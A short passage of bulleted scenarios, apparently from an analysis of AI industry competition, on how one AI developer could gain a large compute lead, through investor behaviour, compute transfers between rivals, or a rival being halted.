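- **Investors and lenders back only the leader.** A market freeze could have this effect if it came when the leader had plenty of cash and its rival was about to raise more. The rival would also need to lack a parent or supplier willing to pay its bills.
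- **The leader takes compute from its closest rival.** If the two have 30 and 20 units and 5 units change hands, the ratio jumps from 1.5 to 2.3, because the transfer counts on both sides. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX was a weaker version of this, since it took chips from a company further behind and left OpenAI's compute unchanged.
- **The closest rival stops.** A court, a regulator, a serious accident or its own choice could halt one developer while others continue. The leader would then be measured against the next company in line, so its lead would be large only if that company were far behind too. At the end of 2025, that would have been hard to arrange, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all within a factor of about 1.5 of each other in compute.
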